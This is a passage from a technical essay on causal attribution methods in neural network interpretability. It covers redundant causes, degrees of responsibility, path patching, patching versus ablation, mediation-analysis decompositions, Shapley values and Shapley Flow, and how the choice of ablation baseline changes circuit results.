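Two of these sets may have only one voter in common. Each voter appears in 252 of them, so counting appearances doesn't single out any voter. All 462 sets leave the same amount of the effect unexplained, so they can't be ranked by that score. By default, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the smaller of two sets with the same score. That rule would exclude the set of all 11 voters, even though it's the only one that lists everything involved in the vote.

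A greedy search would not reveal the tie. It could noise the first five voters without changing the output, but noising any further voter would change it, so the search would keep the last six. Reversing the search order would give a circuit that shares only one voter with the first circuit.

Exact majority votes may be uncommon in trained networks, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a more realistic version, in which several correlated signals feed a function that levels off at high and low values, such as the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose each of the 11 voters contributes +1 on the reference input and −1 on the counterfactual. The full network gives sigmoid(11), or about 0.99998. Keeping eight voters and noising three gives sigmoid(5), or about 0.993, which explains 99.3% of the effect. There are 165 ways to choose those eight. Keeping nine explains 99.9%, and there are 55 ways to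 choose them. The score now rises slightly with each extra voter, but all sets of the same size still get the same score.

### Degrees of responsibility

Another approach is to give each voter a number that reflects how close it was to deciding the result. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper that first appeared in 2003, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

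responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. In a 1001–0 vote the figure falls to 1/501. For the gates in the reference run, each AND input has a responsibility of 1 and each OR input has 1/2, because someone would have to noise the other OR input first.

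This gives each voter in the 11–0 case a single value despite the 462 minimal sets. But the values are not shares of the effect, since they add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote. They can also fail to reflect the size of a contribution. In one example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If the first voter may split the 1,000 votes evenly, the second has a responsibility of 1/2 because the single vote could become decisive, but if splitting isn't allowed, that vote can never matter. The corresponding choice in a network is whether to allow activations between the reference and counterfactual values.

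Responsibility builds on a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which improves on simple dependence by allowing changes to other variables before testing whether the outcome depends on X. As Chockler and Halpern present it, X is a cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. X and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. Some setting of other variables exists under which changing X would prevent the outcome. With X unchanged, the outcome must still occur under that setting, even if any of the variables on the way from X to the outcome return to their actual values.
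3. X contains nothing superfluous.

The second half of condition 2 prevents too many things from counting as causes. Suppose Suzy's rock now reaches the bottle first, so Billy's never hits it. Suzy's throw is a cause, because if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw. Billy's throw is not a cause, even though the bottle would have broken only if Billy threw had Suzy not thrown. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and restoring that fact in the case where Suzy doesn't throw leaves the bottle intact even though Billy throws. This result depends on the choice of variables. It requires a model with a separate variable for each rock hitting the bottle. In a simpler model with only the throws and the breaking, both throws count as causes.

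Halpern later proposed a stricter version, which allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) notes that what people ordinarily call causes often become parts of causes under this version. In the 11–0 vote, changing one vote while the others stay the same doesn't alter the result, so no voter alone is a cause. Changing any six votes does, so each of the 462 possible sets of six voters is a cause. The paper doesn't prove that its definition is the right one. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that it is, and that he can only show that a definition is useful.

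Averaging over inputs can hide further differences. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if nobody knows who has the live bullets, each has an expected responsibility, or degree of blame, of 1/10. Similarly, if ten heads each account for a tenth of the average patching effect, each may contribute a tenth on every sentence, or a different head may produce the whole effect on each tenth of the sentences.

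### The hiker and the boulder

Lewis's chains solve the problem of the assassins by assuming that causation carries over from link to link. The second problem Mueller describes is that dependence often doesn't carry over. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it.

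In the reference case for path patching, there is a boulder, and the hiker ducks and survives. In the counterfactual, there is no boulder. If only the path through the hiker's reaction receives the counterfactual, the hiker doesn't duck, the boulder still arrives, and the hiker dies. If both paths receive it, there is no boulder and the hiker lives. Patching only the path boulder → ducking → survival therefore changes the outcome, although the boulder's total effect is zero. Both results are correct, but reporting only the path's effect could leave readers thinking that the boulder saved the hiker.

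The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar test proposed by Christopher Hitchcock, in which a route is active if the effect depends on the cause when every intermediate variable off the route is frozen at its actual value. In a model with only the boulder, the ducking and the survival, there is no variable off the route to freeze, and the route through ducking is inactive. Adding a variable for whether the boulder reaches the spot where the hiker's head was, and freezing it, makes the same route active. Path patching doesn't need the extra variable because it can send different values along two edges from the same source.

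Mueller cites a result of Halpern's that gives conditions under which dependence carries through a chain from A through B to C. C depends on A if C depends on B, every path from A to C passes through B, and A can bring about every value that B can take. Mueller expects that neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because many components influence B together and many paths avoid it. Every path from earlier layers to later ones does pass through the whole residual stream at the end of a layer, but the stream contains too much to be a useful explanation.

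When researchers assemble a circuit one link at a time, large effects from head A through head B and from head B through head C don't establish that the chain from A through B to C has a large effect. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, for example, the signal could take any route after the receivers. Mueller recommends reading each edge as a local relationship unless a test covers the whole path, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method does.

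A search that requires every component to affect the final output can miss where those components get their information. Mueller re-examined a circuit from earlier joint work, which continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit's components were features, which are patterns that a separately trained network had extracted from the model's activations to make them easier to interpret. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next number, but it had no inputs in the original circuit. Mueller ran the same search again with that feature's activation, instead of the model's answer, as the quantity to explain. The new circuit included features for individual numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. It also included features for citations, which probably reflected the texts in the sample. A search for local links can therefore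 show where a component's information comes from, but it also brings in components that have little to do with the behaviour.

### Enough to change the answer, but not needed for it

Patching and ablation can disagree even when all contributions simply add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a network whose answer is yes if the sum of its components' contributions, plus a constant, is positive, and no if it's negative. Ablation here means deleting a component's contribution altogether. Khemais proves that the two interventions change the score on the reference input by different amounts:

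patching: contribution on the counterfactual input − contribution on the reference input

ablation: −(contribution on the reference input)

A component's patching effect doesn't limit its ablation effect, or vice versa. Khemais constructs cases, including one with three heads, in which patching any one component changes the answer but ablating any one doesn't.

| Run | Constant + three heads | Score | Answer |
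|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −1 | no |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 3.5 | yes |
| Reference with one head patched | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Reference with one head ablated | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −0.5 | no |

Giving any one head its counterfactual value is enough to turn "no" into "yes", yet the original "no" does not depend on any single head. A researcher who only patched would therefore call each head decisive, while one who only ablated would call each dispensable. Conversely, if a head contributes −2 on both inputs, patching it does nothing, but ablating it raises the score by 2 and could reverse the answer.

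The patch and the ablation disagree in the example because they use different replacement values, 1 for the patch and 0 for the ablation. Khemais describes ablation as a change to the network's weights, which affects every input, whereas a patch affects a single run. That difference does not explain the disagreement, because Khemais also proves that, for a single component, editing the weights has the same effect as putting the edited output into the run directly.

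The theorem assumes that deleting one contribution leaves the others unchanged. This isn't generally true of an attention head, since the MLP in the same layer takes the head's output as part of its input. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one, patching a single site moved the score further than switching to the counterfactual input did. Yet when the same site was ablated, the network still gave the right answer on most inputs of the relevant kind. Across 39 ablations, the additive model's predictions tended to be worse where the interaction between components was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The other 25 ablations did not support the clean cutoff that the first 14 had suggested between cases where the additive model worked and cases where it failed.

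## Can the total effect be divided among paths in only one way?

Khemais's additive predictions tended to be worse where components interacted more strongly. Interaction also makes it harder to say how much each path contributed to an output. In the toy model with four heads, the contributions added up, so each head had one correct share of the logit difference. But when two signals affect the output jointly, part of the effect depends on both, and the analyst has to decide how to assign that part to the paths.

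### Two causes, two divisions

Suppose an input reaches the output Y along two paths, one through component A and the other through component B. Both components are 1 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual, and

Y = 2A + B + 3AB

The output is 6 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual, so the total effect is 6 points. The last term, the interaction, adds 3 points only when A and B are both 1.

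| Test | Effect of A | Effect of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising each alone | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Denoising each alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Noising A, then B as well | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Noising B, then A as well | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The separate noising effects sum to 9 because each includes the whole interaction, while the separate denoising effects sum to 3 because neither includes it. Noising one component after the other gives shares that sum to 6, but the component noised first is credited with the entire interaction. A accounts for 83% of the effect if it is noised first but only 33% if it is noised second, in which case B becomes the main route.

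Even if a researcher only wants a ranking, the two tests can disagree when there are more than two components. With two components, they always agree on which effect is larger, provided all the effects are positive, and A comes first in both tests above. But if Y = 2A + B + 3BC, A has a larger effect than B under denoising (2 versus 1) and a smaller one under noising (2 versus 4).

### Pure and total effects

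Medical statisticians ran into the same problem with treatments. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) describe a hypothetical trial in which quitting smoking reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. The fraction of the benefit that bypasses blood pressure depends on a nested counterfactual, Y(1, M(0)), the outcome a patient would have with the treatment if blood pressure, the mediator M, took the value it would have had without the treatment.

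In the worked example, let A be the mediator and let the path through B be the direct route. Treat the counterfactual input as "no treatment" (0) and the reference input as "treatment" (1). Then Y(1, A(0)) is the output when B's path carries the reference input and A's path carries the counterfactual, which is 1. Swapping the inputs gives Y(0, A(1)) = 2. Path patching produces exactly such mixed runs. The four possible effects are:

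- Total indirect effect: Y(1, A(1)) − Y(1, A(0)) = 6 − 1 = 5
- Pure direct effect: Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0)) = 1 − 0 = 1
- Pure indirect effect: Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0)) = 2 − 0 = 2
- Total direct effect: Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(1)) = 6 − 2 = 4

The first two sum to 6, and so do the last two. These are the two orders from the table. Noising A measures its total indirect effect and denoising A measures its pure indirect effect. (The labels swap if the analyst treats the reference input as the starting point.)

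Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, write the nested counterfactual as

average outcome = β₀ + β₁a + β₂a′ + β₃aa′

where a is the treatment sent along the direct path and a′ is the treatment sent through the mediator. In the example, β₁ is 1, β₂ is 2 and β₃ is 3. The two divisions differ only in whether β₃ counts as direct or indirect. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts. The problem was easy to overlook for a long time because, as Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, notes, the traditional linear models assume that treatment and mediator don't interact. The two divisions then agree.

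Another option is to assign the interaction to neither path. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a three-way division, which in the example gives 2 to A, 1 to B and 3 to the interaction. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, divide the effect of a treatment with two mediators into ten components, seven of them interactions. Separating out the interactions is more informative than dividing the whole effect between the paths, but it no longer shows how much of the total effect each path carried.

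The three-way division also depends on which input the effects are measured from. From the reference input, noising A changes the output by −5 and noising B changes it by −4, so the interaction must be +3 for the total to be −6. Here the interaction offsets the separate effects, whereas it reinforces them when measured from the counterfactual input. The number of terms also grows quickly, because each path has a separate effect and each combination of two or more paths has an interaction. Four paths give 15 terms, and ten give 1,023.

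### From two orders to 24

The sequential method works for any number of paths. A researcher puts the paths in some order, switches them one by one from the reference to the counterfactual input, and credits each with the change in output when it switches. The credits always sum to the total effect. Since k paths have k! orders, the method can produce up to k! different divisions.

Daniel and colleagues counted the ways to divide the total effect when mediators affect one another. In their example, heavy drinking affects blood pressure partly through body mass index and partly through a liver enzyme, and body mass index also affects the enzyme. This gives four paths: through neither mediator, through body mass index alone, through the enzyme alone, and through both. Each path's effect has eight versions, because each of the other three paths can be in either state. Picking one version for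 each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. They show that exactly 24 of these sum to the total effect in general, one for each of the 4! orders in which the paths can be switched. Three mediators in a chain give eight paths and 8! = 40,320 divisions.

The two-layer network used earlier to explain path patching has the same four paths. There, f0 tripled its input, f1 returned the amount by which its input exceeded 2, and the total effect was also 6. The path that skips both layers accounts for 1 point in every order, and the path through f0 alone always accounts for 3. The remaining two paths interact inside f1:

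- If the path through both layers switches before the path through f1 alone, their shares are 2 and 0.
- If the path through f1 alone switches first, each has a share of 1.

The 24 orders therefore produce only two different divisions here. In the earlier test, noising only the path through both layers accounted for 2 of the 6 points. That is the correct effect of removing this path from the intact network, but in half of the orders the path's share is only 1 point.

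Daniel and colleagues suggest ways to simplify the choice. If the untreated state is a natural starting point, such as the standard treatment in a drug trial, researchers can measure each path's effect with all the other paths left in that state. But these effects don't generally sum to the total, so expressing each as a percentage of their sum can mislead. In the two-cause example, A's share would be 67% with denoising but 56% with noising. Researchers can also merge paths, such as by counting everything that passes through body mass index as one effect. This reduces the number of orders but hides the distinction between the merged paths.

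### The recanting witness

Medical studies face a more basic obstacle. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial in which 1,249 unemployed people were invited to job-search workshops and 552 received only a booklet. The workshops might increase people's confidence, which could improve their mental health directly or by helping them find work. To separate these two paths, a researcher would need to know how each person would fare if their confidence were at its with-workshop level on one path and its without-workshop level on the other. Statisticians call a variable that needs two conflicting values like this a recanting witness.

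A simplified version shows why even a perfect randomised trial can't settle the matter. Suppose confidence is either high or low, confident people always find work, others never do, and people recover only if they are both confident and employed. In both groups, half the people are confident and half recover. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The workshop affects nobody. Giving people their with-workshop confidence but their without-workshop employment leaves half of them recovered.
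- The workshop reverses everybody's confidence. The same combination now leaves nobody recovered, because each person is either confident or employed but never both.

The same trial data are therefore consistent with either no effect or a fall of 50 percentage points along the path from workshop to confidence to recovery. Which is correct depends on how each person's confidence with the workshop relates to their confidence without it, and nobody can observe both.

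For this reason, another paper called *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) divides the effect along four paths into only three components, leaving two paths merged. Other statisticians replace one of the conflicting values with a random draw from the values of comparable people. Researchers can estimate the resulting effect, but it may differ from the one they wanted. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of effect in simulations with four scenarios and 320 numerical settings. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 56% for the ranking of paths and from 5% to 43% for the sign.

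Neural networks don't have this problem. In the two-layer network, f0 is a recanting witness because path patching sends one of its values to the output and another to f1. Both values are available, so anyone can compute all 32 versions of the path effects, and all 24 divisions, for the same input. Only the choice of order remains undecided, and further measurements can't settle it.

### Paths that matter only separately

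Even without any interaction, the importance of a path can depend on whether researchers test it alone or together with others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a component f0 that outputs approximately −x, alongside a direct connection that carries x to the output. The output is then

Y = f0(x) + x ≈ −x + x = 0

Let x be 1 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching only the direct path changes the output from 0 to −1, and patching only the path through f0 changes it from 0 to +1. Patching both leaves it at 0. Each path therefore appears important when patched alone, but the hypothesis that both are unimportant also passes when they are patched together.

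Here the direct path contributes +1 and the path through f0 contributes −1, regardless of order. These contributions can't be expressed as percentages of the total effect, because the total is zero.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave both paths out of an explanation. For example, f0 might have learned to erase information that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions on the texts under study. They limit the claim to those texts, since the paths may not cancel elsewhere. The shorter explanation is adequate for predicting the output, but it omits the cancellation, which matters to anyone who wants to know what would happen if f0 failed.

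### Averaging over the orders

The most common reply to order dependence is to average over all the orders. In the two-cause example, A's share is (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 and B's is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. These are their Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. It is the only method that satisfies four axioms:

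- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total effect.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the output has a share of zero.
- Symmetry: components that play interchangeable roles have equal shares.
- Linearity: if the output is the sum of two functions, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the two functions.

In the example, the axioms determine the shares term by term. B is a dummy in the term 2A, so those 2 points go to A. The 1 point from the term B goes to B. In 3AB the two components are interchangeable, so each gets 1.5 points. Adding up the terms gives 3.5 points for A and 2.5 for B.

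This improves on the sequential divisions. The shares sum to the total, don't depend on the choice of order, and have the same size whether the researcher noises or denoises. When there are only two paths, they also correspond to an experiment. If a coin toss decides whether B takes its reference or counterfactual value, noising A lowers the output by 3.5 on average.

But the uniqueness comes from the symmetry axiom, which says how to divide the interaction. Without it, a rule that always gave A two thirds of its interactions with B would satisfy the other three axioms. An equal split is reasonable if nothing outside the formula distinguishes the components. In a network, though, one component may come before the other, and a researcher may have a reason to count upstream causes first. Asymmetric Shapley values, a variant, do this by averaging only over orders in which causes come before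 their effects.

For the 24 divisions with two mediators, Daniel and colleagues propose an average with the same weights as the Shapley value. They know of no intuitive interpretation of this average with two or more mediators. They also recommend reporting how much the separate versions vary, which the average hides. In the two-cause example, A's 3.5 would be reported with a range of 2 to 5 and B's 2.5 with a range of 1 to 4. Readers would see that the ranges overlap and know not to rely too much on the ranking.

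### Shapley Flow

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) extended the idea from separate components to the edges of a graph. They designed the method for a model's input features, but the arithmetic also applies to a network's computational graph. In one of their examples, the season affects both rain and whether a sprinkler is on, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. Some methods give the season no credit for the prediction that the pavement is slippery, because the model doesn't use the season directly, while others give it all the credit. Crediting edges can show both the season's influence and that of the variables it acts through.

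The calculation starts with every variable at its background value, which corresponds to the counterfactual input.

1. Choose an edge out of the source and send the new value along it.
2. Continue along one path to the output before trying another branch, and finish all the branches from a component before going back to an earlier one.
3. Each time a path reaches the output, credit the change in output to every edge on that path.
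4. Repeat for every ordering of the outgoing edges, and average the credits.

Programmers call this kind of search depth-first. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg prove that the result is the only assignment of credit that satisfies their axioms. The axioms concern cuts through the graph, each of which separates the source from the output. Efficiency requires the credits of the edges crossing any cut to sum to the total effect. Linearity and the dummy axiom carry over from the Shapley value. A new axiom, boundary consistency, requires an edge that crosses two cuts to have the same credit in both.

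The theorem assumes a fixed graph, fixed background values and a fixed set of permitted orders. Changing the graph or the background values can change the credits. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg exclude orders that are not depth-first because including them could give an edge different credits at different cuts. They don't list symmetry as an axiom but acknowledge that their formulation contains it implicitly. The general form of their efficiency axiom already averages over the permitted orders with equal weight.

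Restricting the orders can change each path's share. Suppose the output is 1 only if three paths all carry the reference input, and two of the paths share their first component. Averaging over all six orders gives each path one third. A depth-first search always takes the two related paths one right after the other, which leaves only four orders. The third path comes last in two of them, so its share is one half, while each related path gets one quarter. Each result follows from a uniqueness theorem, but the two theorems have different axioms.

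Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that Shapley Flow overlooks a feature's independent contribution when other features also influence it. In their example, a first feature with the value 0.2 feeds into a second with the value 0.8, so 0.6 of the second feature's value comes from elsewhere. They say Shapley Flow credits such outside influences only for features with no incoming edges. This objection is fairly weak, because Wang, Wiens and Lundberg added a separate source of noise for each feature in their tests on real data. It matters even less inside a trained network, where the input determines every activation.

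Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which averages over a different set of orders. They report that it is the only method to satisfy four properties: causality, efficiency, externality and exogeneity. Externality requires that a feature's share include what it gains by cooperating with features further downstream, and exogeneity requires that the share reflect only the feature's own independent influence. There are now two methods for dividing credit in a graph, each said to be the only one that meets the right conditions, so a researcher still has to decide which conditions are right.

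The experiments don't help much with that decision. In linear models, Shapley Flow recovered the direct and indirect effects without error, while each of the three methods it was compared with made errors on at least one of the two. But every order gives the same credits in a linear model, so this result can't show that Shapley Flow divides interactions correctly. The nonlinear models had no known correct division to compare with. There were also too many orders to calculate the credits exactly, so Wang, Wiens and Lundberg estimated them from 10,000 sampled orders.

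Averaging can also hide whether causes are redundant or joint, which may be what a researcher most needs to know. It assigns one half to each input of an OR gate, where the causes are redundant, and does the same for an AND gate, where they are joint. The sign of the interaction distinguishes the two gates. Measured from the counterfactual input, the interaction is +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate.

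## How much does the answer depend on the baseline?

Dividing credit among paths assumes that the replacement values, or baseline, have already been chosen. In the AND and OR gates, 0 was the obvious replacement for an input of 1. In a trained network, researchers must choose a baseline because an attention head has no natural "off" setting. They can replace its output with zeros, an average, or its output on another input. The choice affects how important a component appears and can change which one appears most important.

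### Six ways to replace an activation

A component's activation on a given input is the sum of two parts, its average over some set of inputs and a deviation specific to that input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to distinguish two common ablations. Setting the activation to zero removes both parts, whereas setting it to the average removes only the deviation. Researchers also use four baselines other than zero and the average.

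| Baseline | Replacement | A large effect means that the output depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Anything the component supplies, even if it never changes |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of inputs | What varies within that set |
| Resampled | Its value on a random input from the set | What varies within that set |
| Gaussian noise | Its value after random noise is added to key words | Whatever the noise destroys |
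| Matched counterfactual | Its value on an input that differs in one chosen respect | That respect |
| Fitted constant | The constant that does the least damage | Information about the input that no constant can replace |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two heads add the following amounts to the logit difference.

| | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution on the reference input | 2.5 | 0.6 |
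| Average contribution | 2.0 | 0 |
| Contribution on the counterfactual input | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Effect of switching to zero | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Effect of switching to the average | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Effect of switching to the counterfactual | −0.7 | −1.2 |

With zero as the baseline, P matters about four times as much as Q, but with either of the other two baselines, Q matters more. All six effects are correct. The ranking changes because P supplies a large amount that hardly depends on the sentence, and Q's smaller amount varies heavily with it.

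Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later components might rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They also found that it gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, so it repeats its main experiments with averages.

Mean ablation covers many different baselines, because the average depends on which inputs are included. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Ordinary sentences in this task always repeat one name, so an average over them would have preserved the repetition, which helps the model solve the task. They also averaged separately within each sentence template, so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

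Corrupting a prompt with Gaussian noise doesn't require a second sentence. The experimenter adds random numbers to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the words that matter, then usually restores one component at a time to see what recovers. The strength of the noise matters a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still answer correctly with slightly less noise than the original method used.

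### What two inputs have in common

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer matched inputs because these let a researcher vary one thing and hold the rest constant. In their example, a model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that establish that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country.

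Overwriting a component's output with an identical one has no effect, however much the model relies on that component, so more samples wouldn't help. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a version of the computational graph that splits an activation into its mean and the remainder. The mean then counts as unimportant by definition, because a constant can only be replaced with itself. Therefore, no route that such a test identifies can include a path that carries only what the two inputs share.

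The choice of which words to change has similar consequences. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on 500 sentences of the indirect object task. They detected just one of the three name movers when they changed only the second "John" to "Mary", but almost all versions of the test detected all three when they changed the first mentions of both names. Their explanation is that the first change traces which name is the indirect object, while the second traces where the model processes the names.

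Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) conclude in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore fixes the counterfactual for every input, so that competing methods are at least tested on the same task.

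### Completing a number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared baselines on the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N ranges from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small continues with another number 88.1% of the time, often one somewhat larger than N. To find which of its 144 attention heads use N, they treated all paths through one head at a time as unimportant, replaced what those paths carried, and averaged the change in output over 100 pairs of inputs. The replacement came either from the same prompt with another number or from the original prompt with Gaussian noise. The table shows how often the model still continued with a number.

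| Paths replaced | Noise | Another number |
|---|---|---|
| Through head 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Through head 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Through all heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number. Patching in another number preserves this information, which noise destroys, so the chance of a numerical continuation barely changes.

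The baselines also differ in the opposite direction when we consider only which number the model chose. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Replacing the input to all heads with another number changed the output by a KL divergence of 3.39, while noise changed it by 0.88. The swap mainly changed which number came next, whereas noise more often stopped the model from giving a number at all.

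Patching in another number also made fewer heads appear important than noise did. This could be because it correctly excludes heads that detect numbers in general, or because noise puts the network into states it never normally enters, which might make some heads look important when they aren't. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say they can't conclude which set of heads better represents the true mechanism, because they don't know what that mechanism is. The results for heads 5.6 and 6.1 fit the first explanation, but they cover only those two heads.

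### One circuit, many scores

The baseline also matters when researchers test a finished circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used exactly the same procedure. They also retested the 26-head circuit, which had kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced everything else with averages. Depending on the procedure, the score could rise above 100%, meaning the circuit's logit difference was larger than the full model's, or fall below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

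Several changes moved the score:

- Values from single three-name sentences gave lower scores than averages over many such sentences, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating individual edges outside the circuit gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads.
- Ablating at every text position gave lower scores than respecting the positions specified by the circuit.
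- Averaging over more sentences to compute the replacement gave higher scores.

Only the first and last of these concern the baseline. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges and respected the text positions, the median score was well over 100%. This worried them because that procedure is the closest match to the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. They argue that other scores could have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges. This is plausible, but Miller and colleagues retested a finished circuit and didn't repeat the search that produced it.

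A compiled network is a stronger test because its mechanism is known. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer built by Tracr, a tool that translates a program into a network's weights. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. One edge runs from the input to an attention head, and the network uses it only for each character's position.

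The network uses this edge only for position information, which is the same in every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing the network uses, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation, which destroys the position information. Earlier work tested three automatic search methods on this network. All three replaced values with those from other inputs, but they were graded against the circuit needed under zero ablation and seemed to fall short. When graded against the circuit needed under their own baseline, all three recovered it perfectly.

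The program, the weights and the inputs are all fixed, yet there are two correct circuits, so the result is hard to attribute to noise or a poor search. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the indirect object task, they recommend ablating with zeros if researchers want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and with averages if they take that behavior for granted.

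### Neurons that barely change

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much two baselines can differ in a trained language model. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, based mainly on how much setting them to zero affected the answer. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other letter.

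Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing neurons chosen on the first ten questions also cut the margin by 24% on ten other questions. The same neuron had the largest effect on each of the original ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals. This changed the margin by 0% to 1%, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Using the average over other questions also had almost no effect. These replacements did little because the activations barely changed between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12, or about 5%. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that this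 signal contained anything about Paris.

A researcher who relied on the first test could easily have reported that these neurons carry the model's knowledge of capitals. Comparing them with random neurons would not have revealed the mistake, because random neurons mostly don't supply a constant signal that matters as much. But the second test doesn't show that the neurons are irrelevant, since the model loses about a quarter of its margin without them. They might, for example, help the model recognise that a question has two lettered options, as every replacement question also did.

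The disagreement is this large partly because Yavuz chose the neurons by ranking them on the effect of zeroing, which favours those with a large constant output. Yavuz also intervened only at the last position of the prompt, so the results don't rule out that other positions carry information about the particular city.

### One counterfactual input or several

Path patching involves a further choice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give all the unimportant paths one shared counterfactual input, but each could receive its own. In their earlier example, a component V averages the outputs of three components that compute the same function f. With a shared input c, V outputs f(c), but with separate inputs it outputs

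(f(c₁) + f(c₂) + f(c₃)) / 3

Suppose f is 1 if a name occurs twice and 0 if not, and half of the counterfactual inputs repeat a name. On any real input, V is 0 or 1. With three separate inputs, V is 1/3 or 2/3 in six of the eight equally likely combinations. If another component became active only when V was close to one half, it could be active during the test but never on real inputs. The paths through f would then seem important because of a reaction that never occurs in normal use.

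With more copies, the average of the separate values approaches the overall mean of f. In this network, separate inputs therefore have nearly the same effect as mean ablation, while a shared input has the same effect as resampling.

Sharing an input also makes the test less sensitive to how the researcher draws the graph. If an unimportant head is redrawn as two nodes whose outputs add up to the original output, the two nodes together should still be unimportant. A shared input guarantees this because the two values add up to the head's actual output on that input. If the values come from different inputs, their sum may not be something the head outputs on any input.

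The choice of baseline can change whether a hypothesis passes. In the earlier example of cancelling paths, the hypothesis that both paths are unimportant passes when they share an input. If the path that carries x receives 5 and the path that carries −x receives 2, the output is 3 instead of 0, and the same hypothesis fails. Causal scrubbing, which generalizes path patching, usually uses more than one counterfactual input.

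### Staying close to normal operation

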